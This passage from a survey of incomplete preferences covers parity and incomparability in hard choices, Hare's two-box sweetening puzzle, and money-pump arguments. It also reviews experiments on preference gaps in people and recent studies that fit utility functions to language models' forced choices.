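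Anderson's approach can settle a choice that a comparison of outcomes leaves open, but it may not when two obligations conflict and neither is stronger. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to decide whether to join the Free French Forces in England or stay at home with his mother, who needed him. The pupil could recognize both claims and still not know which to meet. Anderson would then need a rule like Sen's, which permits choosing either. She could add that the claim he doesn't meet should still affect how he acts, so if he goes to England, he should do what he can to arrange care for his mother.

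### One job offer under all the rules

In another of Chang's examples, a single parent who is unhappy at work is offered her dream job in a different city. Her young children are flourishing where they are and would be less happy if they moved. After thinking hard, she believes that neither moving nor staying is better and that they are not equally good. The new employer will pay her moving costs if she asks, which would make moving slightly better than it was before, but still not better than staying.

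| Rule | Move and claim the costs | Move without claiming them | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose only an optimal option | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Sen and Raz | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Satisficing, if all three are good enough | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Chang, if moving and staying are on a par | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Chang, if they are incomparable | Neither justified nor unjustified | Not permitted | Neither justified nor unjustified |

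Regan would tell the parent that one option, moving or staying, may really be better, even if she never finds out which. Anderson would need to know more before advising her. If the parent had promised her eldest child not to move until he finished school, she would owe it to him to stay. Sen could reach the same verdict by counting the broken promise as part of what moving involves, which would make staying better. If she has made no such promise, she must still take her children's happiness seriously because she loves them, but that need not rule out moving.

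Sen, Raz and Chang differ most once the parent has decided to go. On Sen's rule, staying remains just as permissible as it was before she decided. Raz would say she shouldn't now stay without some reason for changing her mind, although her reasons for going are no stronger than before. For Chang, if moving and staying are on a par and she has committed herself to the new job, she now has most reason to take it.

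This result is awkward when other people bear the loss. The children will lose as much as before, yet their mother's commitment has tipped the balance of reasons against them. If one of them asks why they have to leave, the more honest answer seems to be the one she can give on Raz's view: that the job is well worth having, that staying would also have been reasonable, and that she decided to go.

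## Incomplete preferences under risk and over time

The parent with the job offer chooses once, and she knows roughly what each option would bring. Gaps in a person's preferences cause more trouble when she doesn't know what her options would bring, or when one choice leads to another. Some decision theorists think such cases show that the gaps are irrational.

### Two boxes and a coin

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) calls preferences like those in de Sousa's version of the small-improvement argument insensitive to mild sweetening. He asks how someone with such preferences should choose when a coin toss determines which of two items she gets.

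Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses the example of a scuba diving holiday and a safari, whose virtues the chooser finds impossible to compare. Suppose two utility functions describe her preferences. The first gives scuba 10 and safari 4, the second gives scuba 4 and safari 10, and $50 of spending money adds 1 on both. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes into which of two closed boxes, then adds $50 to the right-hand box. She may take one box.

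| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Scuba and $50 | Safari and $50 |
| Left box | Safari | Scuba |

On each function, the right box scores 11 or 5, an average of 8, and the left box scores 10 or 4, an average of 7. If she values gambles by their expected utility on both functions, she prefers the right box. But if the coin landed heads, the boxes hold scuba with $50 and a plain safari, and she has no preference between those. If it landed tails, she again has no preference between the boxes' contents. So she knows before opening either box that she does not prefer the right box's contents to the left's.

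Bales, Cohen and Handfield report in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that Hare sees some merit in both verdicts but leans toward a theory he calls prospectism. It permits an option if and only if that option has the highest expected utility on some way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. Any way of filling them must keep the preferences she already has, so each holiday is better with $50 than without it. Both boxes offer an even chance of each holiday, but the right box also contains $50. It therefore has the higher expected utility however she fills the gaps, and prospectism requires her to take it.

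One of Hare's arguments for this verdict is that the money counts in favor of the right box, while nothing she knows of counts in favor of the left. Another compares her choice with an easier one. Suppose a coin flip has decided which holiday is in a single box, and she can take the box with or without $50. Obviously she should take the money. Yet she faces the same chances as in the original choice, an even chance of each holiday, with or without $50.

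Bales and colleagues think the two situations differ. With a single box, she prefers having the money whichever holiday is inside. With two boxes, she would not prefer the contents of the right one, however the coin landed. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an option if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however things turn out. This principle permits her to choose the left box.

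They also argue that it is a mistake to count the money and the holidays as separate reasons. In their example, a man has lost all his clothes in a fire, and a charity lets him choose one of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the suit shop voucher goes in the right-hand box, the casual one goes in the left-hand box, and the charity adds a suit to both. The man would most like a suit together with the casual voucher, which only the left-hand box can give him. But each box has the same chance of containing a suit and the same chance of containing each voucher, so if he counts these items separately, he will mistakenly favor the right-hand box because of the dollar.

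The example works because the value of the suit depends on which voucher comes with it. In the holiday case, $50 is worth as much on safari as on a diving trip, so Hare's way of counting causes no problem.

Bales and colleagues also replace the coin with a die, so that the right box contains scuba only if the die lands on six. With a single box she should still take the money, but with two boxes prospectism no longer requires her to take the right one. On the first function the right box now averages 6 and the left 9, while on the second the right averages 10 and the left 5. They find this change surprising, but it is less so given that the right box now probably contains a safari and the left a diving trip. She can't rank the holidays, so it is natural that she can't rank the boxes.

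### Comparing the boxes case by case

Requiring her to choose the right box still seems odd when she would have no preference if she could see inside. Perhaps she need not prefer it now either.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people should not always share the attitudes of their better-informed selves. Suppose the traveller will go diving in any case, and can choose a ticket that pays $50 on heads or one that pays $50 on tails. She will not be indifferent between the tickets once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. Anyone who thinks she may adopt her future lack of preference has to explain why that attitude is special.

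The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has offered a possible explanation. The point of choosing well among gambles is to end up with better outcomes, and the traveller knows that the right box won't give her a better outcome than the left. Francis and Gustafsson agree about the point of choosing well, but think it supports choosing the right box. They imagine a coin toss between careers in law and poetry, where law pays more and poetry is more fulfilling. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The other reverses the careers and adds a dollar to each salary. Both gambles offer the same chance of fulfilment and the second is better financially, so nothing that makes either career attractive favors the first gamble overall.

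This is the best answer to Schoenfield's argument. The traveller cares about reefs, elephants and spending money. The left box gives her the same chances of reefs and elephants as the right box, but no money.

Comparing gambles case by case also leads to trouble when some cases favor one gamble. Using an example with three equally likely states, Francis and Gustafsson show that preferences form a cycle if we prefer any gamble that is never worse than another and sometimes better, even though this rule seems natural.

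| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Scuba and $50 | Safari | Scuba |
| Gamble 2 | Scuba | Scuba and $50 | Safari |
| Gamble 3 | Safari | Scuba | Scuba and $50 |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in state 1, and she has no preference between their results in the other states. Likewise, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in state 2, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 in state 3. She would prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, although all three offer the same prizes with the same chances. Ralf Bader had tried to make this argument in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), but Francis and Gustafsson point out that his published example doesn't produce a cycle. Bader's paper also favors comparing gambles by their chances of good outcomes.

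This objection does not apply to Competitiveness, which only permits choices and does not require anyone to prefer anything. Ryan Doody similarly argues that a person may choose a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, but need not prefer it. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, he argues that critics have been too quick to reject prospectism for requiring people to choose options that cannot turn out better than the alternatives, but that prospectism has a worse problem.

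Prospectism can even require an option that cannot turn out better and may turn out worse. If someone adds a cent to every prize in gamble 2, prospectism requires her to choose it over gamble 1, even though she would be $49.99 worse off in state 1 and would not prefer its result in either of the other states. This requirement seems more reasonable given that gamble 2 pays $50.01 more than gamble 1 in state 2. She doesn't prefer the result there because she would be diving instead of going on safari, but in state 3 the holidays are swapped. The differences between the holidays balance out, and gamble 2 is ahead by a cent.

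Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the right box. Suppose one gamble gives the traveller a holiday on heads and poison on tails, and another gives her poison on heads and the same holiday on tails. She should be indifferent between them, whichever holiday it is. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Scuba | Safari | Poison |
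| G2 | Poison | Safari | Scuba |
| G3 | Safari | Poison | Scuba |
| G4 | Safari | Scuba | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison and a holiday between two equally likely states, so she should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. She can ignore state 3, where G1 and G4 give the same result. She must then also be indifferent between an even-chance gamble that gives scuba in state 1 and safari in state 2, and one that gives the reverse. So she doesn't care which way round the holidays are in the left box. If they were swapped, the right box would contain the same holiday as the left plus $50, however the coin landed. She should therefore prefer the right box.

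The argument depends on transitivity and the sure-thing principle, the rule that one should ignore states in which two gambles have the same result. People with Allais's preferences reject the sure-thing principle, but usually because they value certainty, and none of these four gambles has a certain result. Unless the traveller has some other reason to reject the principle, she should take the right box.

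### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

The woman choosing a career prefers a coin toss between music and law with a raise to the orchestra job, although she prefers neither career to that job. Her preferences violate Negative Dominance, the principle that a person can prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

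Harvey Lederman proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. He would keep Negative Dominance and look for a new decision theory without independence, which would mean no longer representing incomplete preferences by sets of expected utility functions.

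In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related conflict to argue that no options are incomparable. The conflict is between Negative Dominance and the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Suppose Ann and Ben can either have 5 units of well-being each or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 1. The toss gives each an expected 6 units. If that makes it a better prospect for both, the second principle implies that the toss is better. But if nobody can weigh Ann's well-being against Ben's, neither possible result of the toss is better than 5 units each, so Negative Dominance implies that the toss is not better. Someone who accepts both principles has to conclude that the results can be ranked against 5 units each.

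Francis and Gustafsson would reject Negative Dominance instead. They describe someone choosing between two pay packages for a new job. The plain package is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The mystery package is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar always matters as much to her as the last, and so does each extra day, she should prefer the plain package, because she can expect more of both. But she may be unable to rank the plain package against either possible outcome of the mystery package.

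That preference is reasonable, but it violates Negative Dominance. The principle looks plausible because people usually assume an outcome has a single overall value, in which case a gamble can't be worth more than its best possible outcome. Someone with several acceptable ways of weighing money against time has no such single value. *Hard Choices Made Harder* derives a further impossibility result from Hare's puzzle, so people with incomplete preferences will have to give up some principles that look attractive. It seems best to give up Negative Dominance and Competitiveness and keep the incomplete preferences.

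### Swapping back and forth

Suppose the traveller owns a scuba holiday with $50 of spending money. A dealer offers to exchange it for the safari, and she agrees. He then offers to exchange the safari for the scuba holiday without the $50, and she agrees again. She has no preference either time, so Sen's rule permits both swaps. But she ends up with the holiday she started with and $50 less.

Bales and colleagues describe a version that can go on indefinitely. She swaps scuba for safari, pays ten cents for a slightly better safari, swaps that for scuba, and starts again, spending another ten cents each time. She prefers the better safari even at the extra cost, but has no preference between the options in the other two trades.

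However, nothing forces her to trade again after the first swap. If she keeps the safari, the dealer has made no money. People with cyclical preferences are in a worse position because they prefer each new trade. Showing that gaps in preferences are irrational in the same way would require a series of offers in which a rational person with gaps has to pay.

### Gustafsson's money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs such a series. The traveller has the scuba holiday and knows the dealer will make her up to four offers. If she accepts one, the dealing ends.

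| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scuba, $10 poorer | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Scuba, $20 poorer | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Safari | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Safari, $10 poorer | She keeps scuba for free |

She has no preference between the holidays, even if one leaves her $20 poorer than the other. Gustafsson works backward from the end.

- At offer 4, she has no preference, so she might accept.
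- At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with the safari and $10 less, which is worse than accepting the safari now. Refusing can't get her anything she prefers to the safari. So she should accept.
- At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between scuba at a cost of $20 and the safari. She has no preference, so she might accept.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave her with scuba at a cost of $20, which is worse than scuba at a cost of $10. Refusing can't lead to anything she prefers to that. So she should accept.

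She pays $10 for a holiday that she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

The reasoning at offers 1 and 3 depends on a rule of precaution. In the basic form Gustafsson needs, the rule is that people should keep what they have if the alternative is a later choice between a slightly worse version of it and something they do not prefer to that worse version. He defends the rule by returning to the two swaps that cost the traveller $50. Making both is irrational, so at least one of them must be. He thinks it must be the first, because by the time of the second the $50 is gone and she is only choosing between two holidays she can't rank. He adds that whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the person will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if she would have gone on to keep the safari.

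He excuses the second swap by appealing to Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still bring about, not on what she has passed up.

Gustafsson gives similar money-pump arguments for the other axioms of expected utility, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If the argument for completeness failed, only his argument against cycles of strict preference would be unaffected.

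### Remembering what one has turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions. He disputes the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, because it relies on a crucial assumption that he thinks is probably false. The assumption is that such agents will not follow a rule of never choosing an option when they prefer one they have already turned down. Sami Petersen has since formalized this idea.

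The rule protects the traveller from the dealer. Once she has given up scuba plus $50, she will not accept scuba alone, so she keeps the safari. The rule also protects her from Gustafsson's four offers. If she gets as far as offer 4, she has already turned down the safari at no cost, so she will not pay $10 for it. She can foresee this at the start, refuse every offer, and keep her holiday for free.

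Gustafsson considers a similar rule, which requires people to stick to a plan as long as they do not prefer to abandon it. He agrees that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational about abandoning the plan. The traveller's only reason for not planning to take the more expensive safari was that she could have had the cheaper one, and at offer 4 she no longer can. Letting that reason influence her would be like finishing a bad meal because it was expensive.

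He may be right that abandoning the plan would not be irrational. But neither would keeping to it, since at offer 4 she has no preference against keeping scuba. If she knows she will keep to it, Gustafsson's precaution makes her pay $10 to avoid a mistake she is certain not to make. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do, so it should be just as convincing when she is certain. It would be more natural to conclude that one of his assumptions is wrong. If she unexpectedly took the expensive safari, the fault would seem to lie in that choice, not in her earlier, reasonable confidence, but separability prevents Gustafsson from saying so.

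Broome takes a position between the two. He thinks the pair of swaps is irrational, and he agrees with Gustafsson that merely having decided on something is no reason to do it. But he also holds that people are inconsistent if they intend something and don't act accordingly. A traveller who still intends to take the safari should therefore refuse the second swap, whether or not she thinks about the lost $50. This explanation is attractive, but unlike Thornley's rule, it doesn't cover someone who swaps without forming any intention about what to do next. Bradley, whose holiday puzzle also concerns a sequence of choices, concludes that people with incomplete preferences can be rational over time, but that the relation between preference and permission is subtler than theorists usually assume.

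### What the rule costs

Anyone who follows the rule has to remember what she has turned down. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, complains that Gustafsson leaves memory out. His agents may remember anything, but he thinks their memories should not affect their choices. The traveller's memory has to affect her choices, because if she forgets that she once had $50 with the scuba holiday, the dealer can take advantage of her.

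The rule also treats people with the same preferences and options differently. A traveller who has owned only the safari may exchange it for plain scuba, while one who gave up scuba plus $50 for the safari may not. This would be strange in a theory of which holiday is better, but it is less strange in a theory of how to choose when neither is better, because comparing the holidays does not settle that choice.

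Taken literally, the rule can forbid every option she has. Suppose she gives up scuba with $50 for the safari, and then the safari company goes bankrupt. She can now go diving without the $50 or stay at home. Both are worse than scuba with $50, which she turned down, but she should obviously go diving. The rule must therefore be limited to cases where she still has an option that is not worse than anything she has rejected.

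A more serious gap appears when she faces both risk and a sequence of choices. Suppose she takes the right-hand box, opens it, and is offered the contents of the left-hand box in exchange for what she found. The rule lets her exchange scuba and $50 for the safari, or the safari and $50 for scuba, because neither plain holiday is worse than anything she has turned down, including the unopened left box. But if she would make the exchange whatever she found, she might as well have taken the left box. Her policy scores 7 on both functions, while keeping the right box's contents would have scored 8.

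Someone who accepts Competitiveness will see nothing wrong with this, since she never gives up a holiday that she prefers to the one she ends up with. But the arguments for taking the right box also count against a policy of always exchanging it. To avoid that policy, she has to compare whole plans before she opens the box, choose one that no other plan beats, and stick to it, rather than rely only on a list of rejected options.

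### Whether the rule amounts to completing one's preferences

Once the traveller has given up scuba with $50 for the safari, she will refuse plain scuba, just as she would if she preferred the safari. Some critics conclude that the rule protects her only by making her preferences complete. Gustafsson similarly argues that if agents have to revise their preferences to escape money pumps, the original ones still look irrational.

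But she can follow the rule and still make choices that no complete ranking would allow. Suppose that after she has swapped scuba with $50 for the safari, someone unexpectedly offers to add $10 to her safari or give her back scuba with $50. She has no preference between these options, and neither is worse than anything she has turned down, so she may take scuba with $50. Someone with fixed and complete preferences could not make both choices, because swapping the first time would mean they found the safari at least as good as scuba with $50, and therefore found the safari with $10 better.

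If the traveller foresees all the offers, her behaviour is harder to tell apart from that of someone with complete preferences. She picks a final result that is not worse than any other, and some complete ranking would put that result at the top. But another traveller with the same incomplete preferences might pick a different result, so the ranking comes from her choice and not from her preferences.

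Risk gives the critics a better argument. *Why Not Subagents?* models incomplete preferences as two subagents who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Suppose the traveller, who also has two utility functions, will get one of two equally likely offers. One would add 6 on the first function and subtract 1 on the second, and the other would do the reverse. If she waits to decide until an offer comes, she has no preference and may refuse it. But a plan to accept whichever offer comes has an expected gain of 2.5 on both functions, so she should adopt it in advance and follow it. She will then act as if she preferred to accept each offer.

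If she could make one plan covering every situation she might ever face, and could use coin tosses in it, then any plan that no other plan beats would maximize some weighted average of her two functions, so she would look like a perfect maximizer to an observer.

That is a real but limited concession to the maximizing model. Accepting both of those offers is the best plan for any weight on the first function between 1/7 and 6/7, so adopting that plan doesn't determine how she should rank scuba and safari. Her preferences also don't determine which of the unbeaten plans she should adopt, and nobody has a plan for every situation.

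Bales and colleagues give this last point as a reason to doubt completeness itself, because finite minds cannot hold preferences about infinitely many possible outcomes. Gustafsson replies that a pocket calculator doesn't store every sum and only needs a method for working out the one entered. Similarly, a person's preferences can be complete if she would rank any two options whenever she compared them. This answers the worry about storage. But a calculator follows the rules of arithmetic, which give one answer to every sum, while the traveller may compare the reef with the elephants as carefully as anyone could and still not be able to rank them.

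## What experiments show about people and language models

The traveller who cannot rank a reef against elephants is an invented character, but economists have looked for real people with preferences like hers.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose an experimenter offers a woman a mug or a pen, and she takes the mug. She may prefer it, she may be indifferent between the two, or she may be unable to rank them. Danan (2005) notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences directly only if one assumes that preferences are complete. Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem, since she might take the mug half the time whether she was indifferent or unable to rank the two.

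The experimenter could run the small-improvement test by adding ten cents to the pen. If the participant still sometimes takes the mug, she was not indifferent between the two, unless ten cents is too little for her to care about.

Experimenters can also charge people for putting off a decision. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects pay a small amount to postpone choosing a lottery. Someone indifferent between the lotteries would waste her money by postponing, since she could take either one now and do just as well. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) used headsets instead of lotteries, and 35% of subjects who could pay to defer did so at least once. Most of these people's choices fitted a model with transitive but incomplete preferences better than utility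 maximization.

People may pay to wait because they expect to work out what they want. The headset experiment produced some evidence that subjects who had to choose every time learned their preferences as they went along. Paying to postpone is therefore good evidence that someone has not yet made up her mind, but it can't show that the gap in her preferences would remain after further thought, as Raz believes some gaps do.

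A third method lets people leave the decision to chance. Suppose a bag contains winning and losing balls in unknown proportions, and someone can either bet on drawing a winning ball or take a known chance of the same prize. If she is indifferent between the bet and a 40% chance, she should prefer a 50% chance to the bet. If she lets a coin decide at 40%, 45% and 50%, indifference doesn't explain her choices. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used such tasks and found that about half their subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences of the kind Bewley described. They argue that mistakes and distorted views of probability do not explain this pattern.

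Some people with complete preferences still prefer to let a coin decide. If a bag holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mixture. Someone who dislikes unknown odds could strictly prefer this to choosing a colour themselves. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a mechanism to identify choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain. They found that people randomize because they are indifferent, are hedging, or can't rank the options. An experiment that counts every coin toss as a sign of incomplete preferences will therefore overestimate how often they occur.

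### Gambles on the word of the day

The most informative study let people say that they didn't know. For *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 Americans online and asked them to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Subjects compared each of these with 25 gambles. They could rank either one higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also made all the comparisons in a version that forced them to choose.

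Paying people for their choices is difficult when they are allowed not to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from her rankings of gambles, then paid her according to the choice the estimate predicted in a question she had not faced. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate. Subjects therefore had a reason to rank the gambles they could compare, but not to invent rankings for the rest.

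Thirty-nine per cent of people reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who reported any averaged 3.3 out of 50, and nobody reported more than 17.

Subjects mostly seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said the two were the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones, as one would expect from Raz's example of careers. Ties were more common than gaps, at about 4.5% of comparisons. The payoffs were in whole dollars, which made ties more likely even though the slightest improvement should break one. For someone who gives a verb an even chance and cares only about the average payoff, every gamble whose two prizes add up to $20 ties with the one that pays $9 or $11.

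The gaps did not come mainly from uncertainty about how likely a verb was. Of the subjects who were unsure of the chance, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported one. One subject in the main study was certain that the chance of a verb was 40% and still couldn't rank 14 pairs. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella call this indecisiveness in tastes, and the taste here is how much risk to accept for how much money.

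Nielsen and Rigotti also suggest that many people have gaps in their preferences that they don't know about. When forced to choose, subjects reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated in the other version, and 95% of them did so at least once. Counting every reversal as a sign of a gap would give 98% of people incomplete preferences, but that figure deserves little weight because each person made nearly fifty comparisons. Even a 5% rate of random slips would make about nine people in ten reverse themselves at least once. Stronger evidence is that people reversed themselves most often on the questions that others said they couldn't answer, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of comparisons. But a question that is merely difficult could cause both doubt and mistakes.

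The share of people who report gaps in their preferences depends heavily on what happens when they do. Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments from the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", and only about 10% of subjects showed any indecision. In a 2015 study, people could say they were unsure but still had to name the point at which they would switch from one option to the other, and 87% said they were unsure at least once. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let subjects select several options from a menu so they could express a tie. For nearly 60% of subjects, one of three models of stable preferences that allow ties or gaps explained their choices well.

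These experiments make it hard to maintain that everyone has complete preferences. They don't show that a rational person may lack them, since people can be irrational about preferences, just as they can make mistakes in arithmetic. Someone who says "I don't know how I rank them" may also have a ranking but not know it. The data are evidence against the idea that gaps come only from carelessness. When subjects could report ties and gaps, their strict preferences violated transitivity in 1.7% of cases, compared with 4.0% when they were forced to choose. To learn more about rationality, an experimenter could show people the arguments for completeness, let them think again, and see which gaps remained.

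### Outrage at trading lives for money

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied the kind of indignation that Raz's argument about friendship starts from. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, some people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a small boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money. Others read that the administrator could save only one of two sick children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off.

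Readers condemned the administrator if he kept the money instead of saving Johnny. They also thought worse of him if he saved Johnny after long deliberation than if he did so immediately. But when he had to choose which of two children to save, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

Incomparability explains these reactions poorly. If readers had thought that neither the boy's life nor the money was better, they should have accepted either decision, but they were confident that the decision-maker should save the boy.

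They may have ranked the boy's life far above a million dollars. That would explain their verdict and part of their dislike of the slow administrator, who took a long time to see something obvious. But, as with the billionaire's offer to end a friendship, an expressive norm explains the outrage better. If money is not a reason to let a child die, an administrator who spends the afternoon weighing it has already treated it as a reason. In 1997 the anthropologist Alan Fiske and Tetlock similarly argued that people run different relationships on different terms, and take offence when someone brings market terms into a friendship or a family.

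Tetlock reported in 2003 that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a tragic one, for instance by saying that the money will save other patients. This suggests that they objected partly to how the administrator thought about the choice. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new description also tells them what the money will buy, so a defender of the maximizing model can say that they are now ranking a different pair of outcomes.

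Some people show similar resistance to surveys about nature. To estimate what a wetland is worth, economists may ask households how much extra tax they would pay to protect it. Some people refuse to answer, or write zero even though they care about the wetland. Economists call these protest answers and often leave them out of the analysis, because treating a protest zero as sincere would imply that the wetland was worth nothing to the household.

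A protest answer is ambiguous. The respondent may be unable to compare the wetland with money, she may think no sum could match it, or she may object to pricing it at all. She may also think that the polluter should pay. It would help to ask a follow-up question without a price, such as whether the council should protect the wetland or build a clinic on it. Someone who objects only to pricing can say which she prefers, and someone who puts the wetland above everything will choose it at once, but someone who cannot compare the two will still be unable to choose.

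So the outrage is mainly evidence that people disapprove and that they rank the thing at stake highly. It supports Anderson's view that people object to certain reasons, but gives little support to her view that the goods are incomparable. It also doesn't show that the disapproval is justified. Tetlock's readers were judging someone else's decision without bearing any of the consequences, while a real administrator has to decide how many transplants the hospital can afford.

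### One utility function for a language model

Researchers have recently put the same kinds of question to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

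They then looked for a single set of utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the average utilities differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

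The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. The largest models had cyclical preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

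Mazeika and colleagues conclude from larger models' more decisive choices that their preferences are more complete. But the instructions allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Raz's chooser would also have to name a career under those instructions, and might name the same one every time. The fitted formula can't represent a gap in preferences either, since it gives every outcome a number and treats a 50–50 split as a tie.

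In one example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car and always answered "A", whichever option came first. It chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as an expression of indifference, and they show that averaging over the two orders makes the utilities fit better across many models. But if GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, it would look much more like the woman with the coffee and the tea. The amounts tested, $1,000 and $10,000, are too far from $3,000 to show which description fits.

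### How far the fit extends

Critics object that such choices depend on the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels and rephrasing the request. The rankings stayed much the same. Larger changes to the question matter more. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models the option of a compromise or some other way out of a dilemma. All of them took it more often when told to consider feasibility and resolving the conflict than when given a neutral instruction. A ranking obtained with one instruction may therefore not carry over to another, though this doesn't show that the models are inconsistent, since telling them what to consider arguably changes the question.

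Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found a more serious problem. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over a given rival at least as often as before. Across 16 model configurations, this pattern held across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average, although the models nearly always preferred the better version when choosing directly between two versions of the same outcome. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one.

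The test is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure, and most of the curves did rise overall. Some failures may also come from gaps in the model's ranking. A model that can't rank an outcome against its rival still has to answer, so it may pick the outcome in one question and the rival in the next, even though the outcome has improved. This switch would be incoherent if the model preferred the outcome the first time, but not if it was only picking, and a forced choice can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

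In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the answers are $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both tickets cost the same, a $50 discount on the second should make the person indifferent between them. When asked for that discount directly, the models gave answers that differed from the implied ones by large and persistent amounts. No single dollar-valued utility function fitted both sets of answers. The models were guessing about someone else's preferences, so the result is weak evidence about any preferences of their own.

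Utilities can predict a model's choices very well even if the model is not trying to bring about what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94% of held-back choices. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. If preferences are judgments about what is better, these models may still have them, but the prospect of a higher-ranked outcome did not lead them to produce better work.

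### Whether models separate gaps from ties

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) came closest to asking models directly how they compare values. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two options made up between 48% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. Forced choices had hidden these answers and how they differed between models. Some models mostly chose "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time.

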